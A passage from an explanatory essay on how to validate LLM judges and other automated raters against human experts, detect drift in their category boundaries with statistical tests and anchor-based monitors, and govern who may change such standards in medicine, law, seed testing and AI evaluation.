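Researchers who use LLM judges often have labels from several people and no authoritative answer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether a model is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases:

1. Set one person aside, say Anna.
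2. For each case, check whether Anna or the model agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the share in which she did at least as well as the model.
4. The model beats Anna if its share is significantly greater than hers minus an allowance, ε.
5. Do the same for everyone else, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

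If Anna's share is 85%, the model's is 75% and ε is 0.2, the model only has to exceed 65%. Given enough cases, it beats her on this test even though she agrees with her colleagues more often than it does. Calderon and colleagues justify the allowance by the cost and effort that a model saves. They set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so the test is most lenient when the model would replace experts. That makes sense for a researcher on a tight budget, but it is hard to defend if the labels decide who gets a drug or a legal right.

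They tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o generation, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Passing a task overall could hide large differences within it. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority vote is ideal under their test. The test therefore favors models that keep to the experts' existing standard, including the mistakes most experts share. In the retina study, the majority vote missed 25 of the 210 images that the specialists later agreed were moderate or worse. Under this test, a program would have scored worse for catching those 25.

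Many datasets don't suit this test because different people label different cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by repeatedly drawing three human labels for each case, replacing one with the model's label, and measuring how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the human labels have an agreement score of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall no lower than 0.56. The margin shrinks as human agreement rises, which makes the test stricter for tasks with clear answers.

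Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 71 passed the test with the default prompt and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. One dataset, of simple photographs, also had known correct answers, and people averaged 94% accuracy on it. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on this dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right.

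The test is less informative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also simulated a large and a small group of people with different views. A model that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated. A team that uses this test to replace a mixed panel may therefore lose the smaller group's standard altogether. If that matters, Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately.

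### When more than one answer is reasonable

Sometimes a careful rater would accept two different labels for the same case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that the usual practice of making raters pick one label can distort the choice of which LLM to use as a judge.

Suppose ten people must each choose whether a comment is toxic. Four answer yes and six answer no, so the majority label is "not toxic". But three of the six think yes would also be reasonable. If the researchers ask the same people, whose opinions haven't changed, to mark every reasonable answer, seven mark yes. A website that removes comments when at least half of its raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep this comment under the first method and remove it under the second.

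People and models may also answer differently when more than one answer seems reasonable. If people tend to answer no in such cases and a model tends to answer yes, the model will look wrong even if it would rate the same answers as reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their method selected.

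An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, has an extreme example. The researchers used a set of online comments for which raters had made only forced choices, so they had to assume how many raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. If 40% would have, the ranking reversed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 42% and Mistral Small at 100%.

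The researchers prove that forced choices alone can't supply this information unless the options already cover every combination of reasonable answers. Two remedies are to let raters mark several answers or to add a "maybe" option. Someone then has to decide whether "maybe" counts as toxic, but they do so openly.

### What a validation should report

The most direct evidence that a boundary has moved is the number of cases in each category under the old and new instruments, with cases that moved up counted separately from those that moved down. This takes a larger sample than the tests of agreement do. In the first example, the machine raised the number of positives from 100 to 140 per thousand. In a sample of 100, the rise would be from 10 to 14, with a margin of error of about four either way, so it might be chance. In a sample of 1,000, the rise would be 40 and the margin about 14. The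 sample should also have the same mix of cases as the population the machine will be used on, or the team should reweight the results to match.

Most cases are far from any cut-off, and a reasonable instrument will usually get them right. Errors at the cut-off therefore need to be reported separately. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a program that reproduces radiologists' Kellgren–Lawrence grades. The program recognised 88% of grade 4 knees but only 76% of grade 3 knees. Surgical pathways typically require at least grade 3 for a knee replacement, so a patient whose knee is misgraded as 2 could miss out on a referral, while confusing grades 3 and 4 would not have that effect. A team can add borderline cases to measure these errors more precisely, as long as it leaves them out when calculating the size of each category.

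A team should break down all these figures by subgroup, since a machine can be stricter with one group and more lenient with another while the total stays the same. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that image models consistently missed disease more often in under-served groups of patients. But a breakdown of agreement with experts can't reveal a bias that the experts share. To find one, a team needs another measure of the property, such as the reported pain that Pierson and colleagues used.

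Finally, the people who provide the reference labels should not have seen the machine's scores, for the reasons shown by the AIM-NASH trial. They should also not be the experts the machine is compared with. In the retina study, the three specialists' individual grades had weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.91 with the consensus, but the specialists had helped form that consensus, which probably raised their kappas. The three ophthalmologists had taken no part in it, so their kappas of 0.80 to 0.84 are a fairer comparison for the program.

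## How can a moved standard be detected in use?

A validation shows how an instrument behaved during testing. Suppose a clinic's image model passes its validation, then rates 14% of eczema patients as severe in January and 18% in June. The June patients may have more severe eczema, the supplier may have updated the model, or the clinic may have started photographing patients under new lamps. If dermatologists check the model's grades, they may also have become less willing to overrule it. The clinic can't identify the cause from the monthly percentage alone, because that figure depends on the cases, the instrument and the people who check it. It has to hold some of these fixed and see whether the change remains.

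### Which way do the disagreements go?

The clinic could have dermatologists grade a random sample of patients every month without seeing the model's grades, since clinicians tend to follow a score they have seen. Because the model grades the same patients, any difference between its grades and the dermatologists' can't be due to the patients being sicker.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for such comparisons in 1947. In the first example of 1,000 cases, the machine added 45 positives and missed 5. McNemar's test ignores the 950 agreements and asks whether the 50 disagreements split evenly, as they should if neither side calls more cases positive than the other:

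(45 − 5)² / (45 + 5) = 1,600 / 50 = 32

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 32 is much rarer, since 50 tosses of a fair coin would split 45 to 5, or more unevenly, about four times in a billion. The second machine in that example gets a value of 0 because its 50 disagreements split evenly. Unlike kappa, the test therefore identifies the machine that enlarged the category.

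The essay-marking machine that moved 150 essays from fail to pass and none the other way gets a value of 150.

Opposite shifts in two groups of patients can cancel out, so the clinic should run the test on each group separately. A very large sample can make a trivial shift look important. If 100,000 cases include 550 disagreements in one direction and 450 in the other, the test statistic is 10, which is highly significant, but the share of positives has changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Noise can also cause an uneven split in the disagreements, so the clinic should score the cases again before concluding that the boundary has moved.

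### Plotting the differences

The usual way to compare two instruments' numerical scores is a plot that the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised in the 1980s. Each case is a point, with the difference between its two scores on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. The average difference shows whether one instrument scores higher overall. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between the "limits of agreement", which are lines drawn 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average difference.

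Suppose a new judge marks essays 10 points lower than the old one on average, and the differences between their marks have a standard deviation of 30. The 95% limits of agreement are then −69 and +49. An essay that got 640 from the old judge could plausibly get anything from 571 to 689 from the new one, so with a pass mark of 600 it could pass or fail, even though the average change is small.

If the points on the plot slope downwards, the new instrument is squeezing scores towards the middle, raising low ones and lowering high ones. Even if the average difference is zero, more cases will then pass a low cut-off and fewer will pass a high one. The part of the plot near the cut-off is therefore the most informative.

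In the study of Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found that language models appeared to compress the range of marks strongly. They marked the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But the essays were ranked by those same human marks. Some were in the bottom fifth only because a person had marked them too harshly, and almost any second mark would have been higher. Using the average of the human and model marks instead, as Bland and Altman do, reduces this problem.

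Sunkavalli checked the result on American essays that two people had marked, sorting the essays by one person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other person's. The squeeze remained in two of the four sets of essays, was absent in one and reversed in the other, so a school can't assume that its own essays would show the same effect.

### Scoring old cases again

These comparisons need two sets of scores for the same cases. When a provider replaces a model without notice, the old model may no longer be available, but its scores remain, and the new model can score the same cases.

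Educational testing organisations have long used this method to check human markers. They mix some of last year's answers into this year's pile, without telling the markers which are which. Suppose last year's markers gave the old answers an average of 2.6, and this year's markers give the same answers 2.4. If this year's pupils average 2.5, their score is 0.1 lower than last year's, but the marking is 0.2 harsher, so the pupils have improved by about 0.1.

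Sunkavalli tested how many old essays a school would need to detect a new version of a language model. With 20 essays, a simple test on the change in marks detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a change of only 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli had also predicted that a new version would change how harshly a model marked but not how well it agreed with people. This was wrong. Weighted kappa, which measures that agreement, clearly changed in four of the five cases, so watching it can give some warning. But with 20 essays, a test based on kappa caught the largest change only 77% of the time, and kappa doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient.

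Detecting a moved standard requires putting old cases through the whole measurement again. If a hospital runs its grading program on stored digital scans of old liver biopsies, it will detect a change caused by new software but not one caused by a new scanner. To detect a change caused by the scanner, it has to rescan the glass slides. A plant office can't repeat last year's weather, but it can grow some of the same known varieties every year for comparison.

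### Separating harsh raters from hard cases

Often the experts don't all score the same cases. One may grade mostly difficult cases and another mostly easy ones, so their average scores don't show who is harsher. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, are meant to estimate case difficulty and expert harshness at the same time.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a common version, the many-facet Rasch model:

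log(odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is that rater's threshold between the two scores. Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between "fair" and "good" is 0.3. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 and chooses "good" over "fair" 82% of the time, while a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5 does so 62% of the time.

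Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe, and one of the severe raters also used mainly the middle of the scale. The model ranked the sources differently from the raw averages. Harsh raters explain only part of this difference, because a simpler model that ignored the raters had already moved an AI model trained on human feedback up to second place.

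To detect drift, a team can treat one judge at two dates as two raters. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do something similar with small changes to a prompt, such as typing errors and synonyms. Their model is useful here because it estimates the category boundary directly:

probability of scoring at least k = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

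The threshold β is the quality at which a case has an even chance of reaching score k, and α is how sharply the judge separates cases on either side of that threshold. With α = 2 and β = 1.0, a case of quality 1.2 reaches the score 60% of the time. If β rises to 1.5, the same case reaches it only 35% of the time. If β stays at 1.0 and α drops to 0.5, the case reaches it 52% of the time.

These models need raters to score some of the same cases. If one rater works only on Mondays and another only on Tuesdays, and they share no cases, Monday's low scores could come from a harsh rater or from poor answers. The models also tend to assume that a rater's severity doesn't change, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. A rater who starts the year lenient and ends it harsh would look average, so a team looking for drift has to split the ratings by date.

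Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test results that item response models were designed for. Sunkavalli's data also fitted the Rasch model poorly. The Rasch model still ranked the language models by severity in the same order as their average marks did, but they had all marked the same essays, and averages are enough to rank severity in that case.

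### Betting that the judge has changed

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know within hours that something has changed. Many companies use a language model to score their chatbot's answers continuously and alert staff when the scores fall. The scores may have fallen because the chatbot has become worse or because the scoring model's provider has changed that model. If staff guess wrong, they could withdraw a chatbot that works well or ignore one that doesn't.

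*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that distinguishes a changed judge from a worse chatbot. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a strong, more expensive judge scores 30% of them. The monitor also uses an anchor set of 200 old answers with fixed human labels. After every five new answers, the current version of the strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A worse chatbot can't affect these old answers, so if the gap between the strong judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

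The monitor measures this evidence as the winnings from a series of imaginary bets. It rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the judge and the human label agree. Suppose the gap averaged 0.50 at the start. The monitor begins with a fund of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, it multiplies the fund by:

1 + λ × (0.50 − new gap)

The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the fund has no tendency to grow. If the judge has become harsher and the gap now averages 0.45, a stake of 1 makes the fund grow by about 5% per anchor. It would reach 100 after about 95 anchors, or 475 new answers. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth, but the monitor can raise its stake. The monitor uses other funds to bet that the judge has become more lenient, and each criterion in the rubric has its own pair of funds.

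In Li's main test, the rubric had five criteria, so there were ten funds, and the alarm went off when any of them reached 100. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning £1 into £100. Together, the ten funds therefore have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if staff check them after every anchor.

An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property. Its 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test, and the overall risk rises when the test is repeated after every new anchor. Li tried this with a z-test on the most recent anchors, a method Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% of such streams in a second dataset, of summaries. The betting monitor's rate was 3% on both datasets.

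### Naming the system or the judge

A harsher judge lowers both the chatbot's and the anchors' scores, so both alarms can go off. Li's rule attributes the change in scores to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or within a set number of answers after the chatbot alarm. If the anchor alarm comes later or not at all, the rule attributes the change to the chatbot.

To imitate an unannounced version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 answers. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor caught the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. Another comparison in the paper gives the rate as 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. On the summaries, the monitor caught the change in 50 of 60 runs.

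Detection depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, the monitor caught only 4 of 60 changes on each dataset.

The monitor never attributed this version change to the chatbot, but that was an easy test, because the chatbot alarm responds only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt. With a wait of 300 answers for the anchor alarm, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly identified the chatbot in the other 10. With a wait of only 50 answers, it identified the chatbot in 29. On the summaries, a wait of 300 produced no mistakes. The chatbot had also become worse in half of these runs, but the rule isn't designed to detect that, because it treats the scores as unreliable until someone has recalibrated the judge.

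The whole arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and the anchors account for 20 percentage points of that. A cheaper version, at 21%, missed most real declines in the chatbot's quality. These figures cover only calls to the models. If a person needed five minutes to label each answer, 200 anchors would take about 17 hours.

Li's monitor tracks the average gap, so it could miss a change like the one between the two Gemma judges, where shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A company that cares about one cut-off would do better to bet on pass-or-fail verdicts and include plenty of anchors near that cut-off. Li also pools all topics to keep the number of funds small, so a judge that had changed only on questions about computer code could go undetected for a long time.

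### When the anchors no longer resemble the cases

A judge can give every anchor the same score as before and still become less accurate on current cases. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the cases have changed. The judge would still score any given case as before, so strictly no boundary has moved, but its verdicts on the new cases no longer match what people mean by the standard.

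Their experiments used conversations between customers and online shops, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. Software rewrote the judge's prompt at intervals to fit the human scores so far. After the 214th turn of conversation, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of scores. The nearest rewrites came at turns 163 and 265, so the model and the prompt stayed the same for about 50 turns on either side of the change.

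With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and a method that rewrote only the rubric, the typical error in one kind of stream rose from 0.38 points before the change to 0.67 after it. After further rewrites, it was 0.48 by the end of the stream. The original, untuned prompt seems to have done better after the change, since the published figures imply that its error fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The tuned prompt had probably become too specialised in the earlier cases, as Kleinkop and colleagues suspect, though they say their experiments don't prove it. The judge also received an immediate human score for every turn, which a real company could rarely provide.

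Anchors alone would have missed this loss of accuracy. A team also needs experts to label a sample of new cases, and the two checks together narrow down the cause:

| Judge's scores on old anchors | Judge's agreement with experts on new cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The cases changed, and the new share of positives is probably real |
| Different | Lower | The judge changed |
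| Same | Lower | The judge handles new kinds of case badly, or the experts changed |
| Different | Same | The judge changed and the experts followed it |

If the anchors' scores are the same but agreement on new cases has fallen, the team can ask the experts to relabel some anchors without seeing the old labels. If the new labels have shifted from the old ones, the experts now judge the cases differently.

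Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time so that they reflect the current standard. If a team relabelled them all at once, any shift in the experts' standards would enter the new baseline unnoticed. The team would see such a shift if it replaced only a few anchors at a time and had the same experts relabel some of the old ones in the same session.

### When people's standards move

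People's standards can shift within an hour. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The others, for whom the mix stayed the same, judged the last 200 dots almost exactly as they had the first 200.

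In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent and paid them for being consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared with more complex categories. People saw more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and people acting as an ethics committee rejected more ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

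This could easily happen to the people who check an AI system. If a company's chatbot gives fewer harmful answers each year, its reviewers may start to count milder answers as harmful. The measured rate of harm would then fall more slowly than the real rate, and a judge whose standard hadn't changed would seem to have become too lenient.

The effect sometimes reverses. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with many studies, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Feedback seems to make the difference. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When they learned after each picture whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to give a positive answer when positives were rare. Without feedback, the result leaned slightly towards Levari's effect, but this could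 have been chance. A reviewer who never learns the right answer may therefore drift in the opposite direction from one who learns it every time.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe research in which the effect appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's, so it may also depend on what people have learned to expect. They then trained a tiny neural network, far simpler than a language model, on a category that became rare. It recognised 61% of the rare cases and nearly all the common ones, the opposite of what Levari's participants did. That fits the findings on feedback, since the network had received the correct answers during training.

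Language models show a related effect when they judge many cases in one conversation. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6% straight after an acceptance. Two other models behaved similarly. If the proposals improved overall, such a judge might become stricter with all of them, as a person might, even though nobody had updated the model.

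The remedy is easier to apply to a model than to a person. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that a model's earlier verdicts slightly shift its later ones, mostly in cases where it was already uncertain, and recommends starting a fresh conversation for each case. If a company puts many cases in one conversation, it should place the anchors among them. A judge that sees each anchor alone could pass every check while the other cases in the conversation keep moving its boundary.

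## Who may change the standard, and by what procedure?

Monitoring can show that a boundary has moved, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the move. A government agency that changes a standard openly usually has to follow a procedure set by law. But a standard can also change because of a new program or cut-off, and the person responsible, who may be a programmer, a purchasing officer or a supplier's engineer, may not realise that they are making a decision about the standard.

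### Rules written by programmers

American law protects people from government agencies in two ways. If an agency decides about one person, for example whether to stop a benefit, it must notify that person and hear their side. If it makes a rule for everyone, it can't hear everyone, so it normally publishes the proposal, invites comments and gives reasons. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems both decide individual cases and make rules, without either safeguard. Programmers often change a rule when they translate it into code, and the public can't see or debate the new version.

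In the main example, programmers changed who received benefits in Colorado, although the statutes stayed the same. Between September 2004 and April 2007, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One made the system deny Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another made it give food stamps to students who didn't work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

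The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications they sampled and 41% of the Medicaid cases. Caseworkers had reviewed and finalised the decisions, but their review evidently did little to prevent errors. Citron points to research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer. Even after newspapers reported the rule about cancer patients, the state took about two years to correct it.

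A lawyer could at least identify Colorado's errors by comparing the code with the statute. Citron warns that less dramatic distortions might never be discovered, and this seems even more likely with a standard such as "clearly distinguishable". The plant treaty doesn't specify how many days apart two ryegrasses must be, so a program could lower the threshold by half a day without breaking any identifiable rule.

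Individual appeals are also a poor way to catch such changes. When American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed, they weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. If an expert would charge $100,000 to work out how a program makes its decisions, and a wrong decision costs an applicant $500, no single hearing justifies the expense. But if the same fault affects 2,000 people, finding it is worth $1 million. Citron argues that the courts' test handles this comparison badly. An agency avoids the problem if it examines the program once, before using it.

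### Rules bought from a supplier

US Senator Gary Peters stated in 2023 that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors (*Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, 2024). Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that buying such a tool can amount to making policy. The model comes with a confidence threshold and a balance between false positives and false negatives, and the agency usually has no input into either.

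Mulligan and Bamberger begin with COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use. The state explained that men and women got the same assessment, but that the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Suppose a raw score of 6 is high among women but average among men. A woman with that score would fall into a higher risk category than a man with the same score. The choice of comparison group therefore helps to set the category boundary, and as far as Mulligan and Bamberger could tell, Wisconsin had left that choice to the supplier. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined to hear it.

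Other agencies know just as little about what they have bought. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies in 23 states were using. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how anyone would measure its success.

Public purchasing law is meant to secure a good price and fair competition, so it generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract, not the applicants whom a new threshold excludes. Some local governments may acquire AI without the usual bidding process, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*.

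Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy by consulting technical experts, assessing the likely impact, hearing the public and giving reasons. They also propose "contestable design", in which software shows users the settings that involve value judgements and lets them revise those settings. A clinic could then see that its model classifies eczema as severe at scores of 0.62 or above, and find out which patients would qualify at 0.58. But contestable design needs a rule about who may change the cut-off, because if any member of staff could change it without explaining why, it would be easier to move without anyone noticing.

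### Experts didn't publish their rules either

One could reply that the old system was no better, since no office published a proposal or invited comments when an examiner grew stricter over ten years. The European Medicines Agency, in its opinion on AIM-NASH, called pathologists' grading of liver biopsies subjective and prone to variability, and part of the case for the tool was that the disagreements had persisted despite efforts at training. Software at least applies one rule to everybody, as its supporters point out.

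A published formula can be easier to check than an expert's judgment. Kristensen could find the error in COYU because the formula was available to read, whereas nobody could have found a similar error in an examiner's sense of what looks uniform.

Experts' standards drift too, which is a good reason not to prefer experts automatically, but changing a formula still requires a procedure. A stricter examiner affects only some applicants, while a new formula, like a rule, applies to all of them from the day the office installs it. The office can also review what will change before it installs a formula, an opportunity it never has when experts drift slowly.

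Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies hold their powers largely because they have expertise, so an agency that hands its judgement to a program it doesn't understand weakens its claim to decide. They conclude that agencies should adopt only tools that strengthen that claim. A formula like COYU could pass this test, since the office's statisticians can explain why it sets the limit where it does. A purchased model would fail it, even if it were more accurate, if nobody in the office could explain its threshold.

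### How plant offices and seed laboratories change methods

Plant offices make these decisions through UPOV. Experts from its members meet in technical working parties, which send proposals to its Technical Committee. In June 2026, China suggested revisions to TGP/8, the guide that contains COYD and COYU. According to UPOV's *Report adopted by the Technical Working Party on Testing Methods and Techniques* (2026), the experts asked China to identify missing topics and priorities, with help from ten other members and the International Seed Federation, an industry body. UPOV publishes these reports, so a breeder can learn that a formula is under review well before an office uses it to decide an application.

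UPOV gives offices very little guidance on switching methods. The "Changing Methods" section of TGP/8 is two sentences long. It warns that a change of method "may have a significant impact on decisions" and asks offices to consider seeking consistency in decisions to change methods. Read literally, this consistency concerns when and how offices change their methods, and doesn't require a new method to give the same verdicts as the old one. The section also sets no limit on how many verdicts may change and no period for running both methods in parallel, so Britain's test centres ran both versions of COYU by choice.

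The process is also slow. The United Kingdom had not completed the switch 18 years after Kristensen reported the bias in COYU. If offices had been unable to offset the fault with a lower probability level, it would have affected breeders for all that time.

A breeder whose application fails can appeal under national law or, in the European Union, to a board of appeal at the EU's plant variety office.

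Seed laboratories, which test seed lots for qualities such as purity and germination, have more detailed rules. *Introducing New Technologies Equivalent to the Human Analyst for Seed Analysis* (2024), a policy of the International Seed Testing Association (ISTA), covers machines that act as "a different or additional pair of eyes". A laboratory doesn't have to validate the test method again for such a machine, but it must verify that the machine is competent, much as it would for a new member of staff. A technology that isn't equivalent to an analyst needs a full validation. Those proposing a technology are supposed to discuss with ISTA's technical committees whether it needs verification or full validation.

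The laboratory must document how it trained the machine, which species the machine can handle and how often someone checks its performance. It must also enter the machine in proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse test samples and ISTA or another organiser compares the results. Every result must be traceable to a particular machine, and ISTA's auditors must have access to the data. A machine that runs a test on its own needs supervision and must meet the same requirements as a human analyst.

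These checks would probably expose a machine that had become stricter than analysts elsewhere. They would be less useful if most laboratories bought the same model and its maker updated every copy at once, because the results would still agree. ISTA also says that a machine used only as a visual aid may not need separate verification unless it makes the decision for the analyst. That exemption looks too generous, since Colorado's caseworkers also formally made the decisions.

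### What the regulators fixed about AIM-NASH

Drug regulators "qualify" a tool by accepting it for a stated purpose, so that each company using it doesn't have to defend it from scratch. In its opinion on AIM-NASH, the European Medicines Agency accepts the program only for helping a single central pathologist select patients and assess results in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs. Laboratories should scan the slides with the Aperio AT2 scanner.

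The opinion is also valid only for the tool in its "locked" state, with no further training. The user manual in the agency's file, PathAI's *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), is for version 1.5. If PathAI makes a major change, such as adding a relevant amount of training data, it must produce new validation data and may need a new qualification. The agency has no procedure for approving smaller changes to a qualified tool, so a drug company whose trials used an altered version must document even minor changes when it applies to sell the drug.

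This is the strictest of the arrangements described here, but nobody has defined the border between major and minor updates. PathAI might reasonably consider an update minor if it raised every fibrosis score by only 0.1, even though that would change which patients a trial admits. The agency could define the border by having PathAI rescore a fixed set of biopsies and limiting how many may change grade.

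In 2023, after an international consensus process, specialists renamed NASH as MASH and partly changed its definition, while the tool stayed locked. The agency discussed whether this affected the tool's validity and decided that it didn't. So an open revision of the written standard can also raise the question of whether an old tool still fits.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the program in December 2025, also for MASH trials. Under the FDA's announcement (2025), pathologists accept or reject each score and are fully responsible for the final interpretation. Unlike the European opinion, the announcement does not mention a version. The version matters because, according to PathAI (2025), drug companies can now use the program for its qualified purpose without another review by the FDA's drug centre. PathAI also states that the program is not for diagnosing patients.

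Both regulatory processes took years. The European agency gave advice on the planned development in 2021, received the application in June 2023, opened a draft to public comment for seven weeks and adopted its opinion in February 2025. According to a history PathAI supplied to the European agency, the company first met formally with the FDA about the tool in January 2020, almost six years before the American decision.

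### Approving changes in advance

For AI in medical devices, the FDA has found a way to avoid reviewing every update. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
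- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan once. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application, although some other changes will still need one, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The guidance's recommendations aren't legally binding, and they cover devices, not tools qualified for drug trials.

A plan like this could limit criterion drift directly. For example, a company that sells software for classifying breast density could promise to run each new version and the original on the same 5,000 stored mammograms. It could also promise to release the new version only if no more than 50 women move into the dense categories and no more than 50 move out. The FDA would then know in advance how far the boundary could shift. If the plan required only that agreement with radiologists not fall, the company could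 move the boundary with the FDA's permission.

### Guidance for LLM judges

People who evaluate AI systems have guidance but very few binding rules. NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency says it aims for voluntary adoption and doesn't plan to publish the comments it receives. Commenters can still publish their own, as Princeton University researchers did in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). This consultation covers good practice in general, and nobody has to consult the public before replacing the judge behind a particular benchmark.

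In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It wants evaluators to treat the decision to automate grading as a separate step, because automation can tempt them to measure whatever a machine scores easily. It also wants them to check the automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

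Evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders to compare models fairly, but they can't keep using a grader that its provider has withdrawn. The International Network also recommends version numbers that show when an evaluation's design has changed significantly, but leaves evaluators to decide whether a new grader counts as a significant change. Evaluators should keep the grader's logs and record the versions and settings they used so that an auditor could reconstruct a change later, though keeping the logs does not make them public.

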